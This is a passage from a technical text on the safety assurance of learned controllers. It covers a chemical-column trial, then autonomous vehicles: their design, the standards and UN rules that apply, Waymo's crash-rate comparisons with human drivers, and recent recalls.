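| Searches for failures, including a planted fault | The search misses the fault or finds a failure that nobody has fixed |
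| Months of proposals reviewed by operators | Operators often rejected settings, and nobody found out why |
| A trial under automatic control | The controller could cause too many trips |
| Practice in manual operation | Some shifts have nobody who can run the column by hand |

The trial needs a numerical limit. Suppose the plant's analysis allows one demand on the trip a year, and other causes such as pump failures account for half of that. The learned controller may then cause at most 0.5 demands a year. Showing this by counting demands alone would take six years in which the controller caused none.

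The engineers can get an answer sooner by counting how often the conventional controller takes over. In a six-month trial, it takes over 12 times and prevents a trip each time, which gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 39 takeovers a year. The developers also simulate 100 takeovers from states that the learned controller actually reached. All of them succeed, so the chance of failure is below 3 per cent. Together, these limits mean there could be up to 1.2 trips a year, so the assessor refuses approval even though every takeover succeeded.

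The developers then simulate 200 more takeovers, again without a failure. The upper limit on the chance of failure falls to 1 per cent, and the estimate falls to 0.39 trips a year. Each limit has a 5 per cent risk of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent. The assessor accepts this because the trip is independent and fails on only a few demands in a thousand.

Nobody has explained the controller's individual commands, and the assessor doesn't require an explanation for this loop. But the engineers must find out why the conventional controller took over each of the 12 times, since several takeovers with the same cause could point to a fault that will become more common. The approval covers one version of the controller on one column. It ends if the developers retrain the controller, if the feedstock leaves the tested range, or if the conventional controller takes over more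 than 19 times in any six months.

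## Learned controllers in autonomous vehicles

An assessor could approve the controller for the steam valve because the feedstock stays within a known range, a separate trip protects the column, and the column settles once its heat is off. A car on a public road has much less protection of this kind. Engineers can restrict a driverless taxi to mapped streets in one city, but other people keep changing the conditions in that operating domain, so the engineers can't list everything that may happen there, from a mattress in the lane to a police officer directing traffic by hand.

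No fence keeps people away from an autonomous car. An independent protection system is also harder to build for a car than for a process plant, where a gauge can measure the pressure in a column directly. No instrument can directly measure whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, so an emergency brake that has to catch the main system's mistakes may need learned perception of its own.

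A car often cannot stop safely right away, since stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. If the next lay-by is 600 metres away, a car travelling at 30 m/s must continue to detect its surroundings and steer for at least 20 seconds after a failure.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

In a modular design, separate programs handle the stages of driving. Neural networks first turn the camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and type. A prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planner then scores possible paths against written rules, such as stopping at a red light or keeping 1.5 metres away from a cyclist, and a conventional controller steers the car along the chosen path. A car with this design can depend heavily on machine learning without having a learned controller.

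In an end-to-end design, developers train one network to turn camera images into a path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver assistance software, which a human driver has to supervise, describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Many designs fall in between, such as those that keep the list of objects but feed it to a learned planner.

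The list of detected objects in a modular driving system helps analysts trace a failure. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With an end-to-end network, the investigators would have had the sensor data and the planned path, but not necessarily a record of the steps between them.

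The same list also discards information. A planner that receives a box moving at 1 m/s cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. An end-to-end network can use whatever the camera shows, and nobody has to write a rule for every situation. The price is that an analyst has less to inspect:

| Analyst's question | Modular design with written rules | End-to-end design |
|---|---|---|
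| Did the car detect the pedestrian? | Look in the list of objects | Only indirect evidence, unless the network has an extra output for objects |
| Which rule applied? | Read the planner's code and log | No written rule; vary the scene and observe the path |
| What does a change affect? | Retest the module, then the whole car | Retest the whole car |

Adding an output that lists detected objects doesn't fully solve the problem. The network may list a pedestrian correctly and still base its path on other information, just as some driving models produce written explanations that have little influence on their driving.

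A car can be unsafe even if its planner follows hand-written rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source modular system whose planner consists largely of hand-written code. In simulation and on a test track, it showed only 6 of the 14 competencies they tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. An analyst can read Autoware's planning rules, but the rules evidently don't cover enough situations, or don't cover them well.

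### Where the training takes place

Research papers by driverless-car developers describe training mostly on recordings and in simulation, so the random trials that reinforcement learning relies on need not take place in traffic.

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo trained a network to imitate 30 million recorded examples of human driving. Imitation alone was not enough, because competent drivers seldom drift out of their lane or nearly hit something, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The researchers therefore altered the recordings to shift the car from its true position and add a path back, and they penalised the network for collisions in the altered scenes.

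*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Lu and colleagues at Waymo and Google, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. In the most difficult scenarios, this reduced failures by over 38 per cent compared with imitation alone.

Exploration has also taken place on a real car. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues from the British company Wayve let a full-sized car learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. This small, supervised experiment is weak evidence of how companies train the software in their fleets today. Research papers in general cannot settle that question, so an analyst should ask the developer.

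Cars in service contribute to training only through their recordings. Engineers select useful scenes, retrain the networks on central computers and install a new version. Waymo, which operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, says it evaluates every new candidate configuration against acceptance criteria before release. Its cars may still meet situations in traffic that nobody tested, and each new version raises the question of whether evidence from earlier versions still applies.

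### Which standard covers which danger

Suppose a driverless car brakes too late when another vehicle cuts in. Four documents may apply, depending on the cause.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a radar failing because its cable breaks. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: severity (up to 3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (up to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest.

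Late braking on a motorway could rate 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If an attentive driver can usually brake in time, controllability might rate 2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability rates 3, which raises the hazard to ASIL D. The standard's target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. As with IEC 61508, this target covers broken parts but not wrong outputs from a working network.

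ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault. For example, a working radar may miss another vehicle in heavy spray, or the planner may wrongly predict that the vehicle will stay in its lane. Engineers look for the triggering conditions that lead to such harm and classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system. It therefore fills the gap that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262's definition of a hazard.

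ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components themselves and is used alongside the other two ISO standards. If the training recordings contained too few examples of vehicles cutting in during rain, engineers would use it to ask what the data should have contained, who checked them, and how anyone would notice the weakness after release. It leaves developers to justify their own acceptance limits. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard.

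UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. The safety case must also address maintenance, remote staff, and what happens to passengers after the car has stopped. Under the standard, developers attach measurable indicators to their claims and monitor them in service, but there is no maximum crash rate. If the safety case assumes one sharp cut-in per 1,000 hours and the fleet records 20, the developers have to revise the safety case even if no car has crashed.

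Late braking can involve all four. A team that has done excellent work under ISO 26262 may have shown only that its computers run the network reliably, and the network may still be badly trained.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation, numbered 185 in draft changes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, and takes effect through national law.

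Reports differ on when the new global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. The Straits Times gives January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after adoption. The two dates may refer to different legal instruments. A manufacturer should check the date and the national law for each market.

According to WAM, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, evidence that their simulators are credible, continuous monitoring after release, and a data recorder in each car. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that the rules set no single performance limit, so manufacturers have to argue in their safety cases what "competent" means. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on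 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

The newest comparison, produced by Waymo, covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

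| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact, so they account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covered 56.7 million miles.

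A more independent study reaches a similar conclusion from less data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examines about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, required companies to report them until it raised the threshold in June 2025. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

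By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The study still depends on mileage that Waymo supplied, and Teoh and Kidd have written recommendations with Waymo researchers on how to make such comparisons.

A car that brakes abruptly might avoid hitting others but get hit from behind more often. This matters for learned control because a network can brake for reasons that the driver behind can't see. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more.

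In Waymo's newer data, 88 front-to-rear crashes caused injuries, compared with an expected 169. At intersections, 15 crashes caused injuries, compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes, so an analyst looking for weaknesses in its braking would start with those crashes.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report, but the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted the human rate towards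 the busier districts where its cars operate.

Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only about 64 per cent below the regional benchmark of 1.9. The second comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars drive on harder streets than the regional average. The fleet does better under either benchmark, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than a narrow statistical interval suggests.

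Empty cars also affect injury figures. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44 per cent for occupied driverless cars, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These shares measure how severe the crashes were, not how often they happened. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries. The reply is good, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

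The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with that benchmark can show that replacing today's average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not that the cars drive as well as a competent, attentive person, the standard the UN rules require. Waymo uses simulations to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it has no crash rate for such drivers in real traffic because nobody records how many miles they drive.

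Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be involved in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so driving that far without one is weak evidence of a lower rate. The fleet has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires of a fleet with no deaths. Waymo counts deaths as serious injuries and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare them separately. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the rarity of catastrophic crashes and the fleet's restriction to pre-mapped urban roads.

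The total also combines many software versions. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo software older than a release of 7 November 2024. Waymo argues correctly that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each part. But if a new version had become worse in one situation, the change could go unnoticed in the average for a long time. The comparison also excludes motorways, so it provides no evidence about driving there.

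Waymo's results do not apply to its competitors. Operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against comparing raw crash counts, since a larger fleet has more opportunities to crash.

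Crash rates reflect the whole service, including its sensors, maps, written rules, networks, remote assistants and choice of streets. A low rate is strong evidence that the combination works in the cities where it was measured, but it can't show how much learned control contributed.

### Recalls and investigations

Recalls give more detail about individual failures because the manufacturer describes the defect in a report to NHTSA. For a driverless fleet, a recall is often a software update. Three recent Waymo recalls and one investigation involve quite different parts of the system.

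#### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for the bus but drove on too early. The report mentions a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles. The cars had stopped, so they had presumably recognised the bus, and the problem seems to lie in the rules for when to move again rather than in perception alone.

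Waymo had installed new software on every affected car by the time of the report in December 2025, but this does not show that the update works. The Austin school district had reported further violations in November, after Waymo said that it had updated its software to fix the problem. Engineers can check such a fix by replaying recorded encounters with school buses on the old and new versions, repeating them on a test track, and then counting encounters and violations in traffic. After 300 encounters without a violation, they can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a violation per encounter is below 1 per cent. This would not be enough for a fleet that meets hundreds of school buses a day, because a rate just below 1 per cent could still mean violations every day.

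#### Driving into flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas slowed down and then entered a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to the recall papers quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a lane that may be flooded. The car could therefore detect possible flooding and still respond wrongly, which bears on how its speed was decided, whether by a network or a written rule.

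Waymo first changed how it operated the cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates the operational changes to the day of the incident, and The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes tighter weather limits and updated maps. In May, engineers were still working on a permanent software fix. Restricting the operating domain is sensible because it can be done before anyone understands the faulty decision. It does require weather data good enough to keep the cars off a road before it floods, and an analyst can check the data separately from the driving software.

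#### Entering closed construction zones

Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in June 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the software may let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the recall entry, states that Waymo's 16 June update lets the software detect when the car is in such a zone and avoid entering one.

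The remedy combines detection of construction zones with a rule about where to drive. A car that detects a zone but has no safe way out of it may stop in a motorway lane, and a car that detects a zone where none exists may brake for no reason. Engineers would therefore have to test both parts of the remedy, on ordinary motorways as well as in construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out motorways, so none of this driving counts towards it.

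#### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The agency opened an investigation, which doesn't mean that it has found a defect.

This case may bear most directly on learned control, if a network set the car's speed. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead, the brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². At 11 m/s (about 25 miles an hour), the car hits the child at 7.4 m/s. At 7 m/s, it stops with 2.4 metres to spare. Perception and braking are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the speed set before the child was visible.

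A monitor that reacts only to detected objects would act too late if a child stepped out from behind a parked car near a school. Developers can add a rule that limits the car's speed on streets near schools where parked cars block the view. If a neural network sets the speed instead, they need to test it both with and without a child stepping out, and the car has to slow down in both cases.
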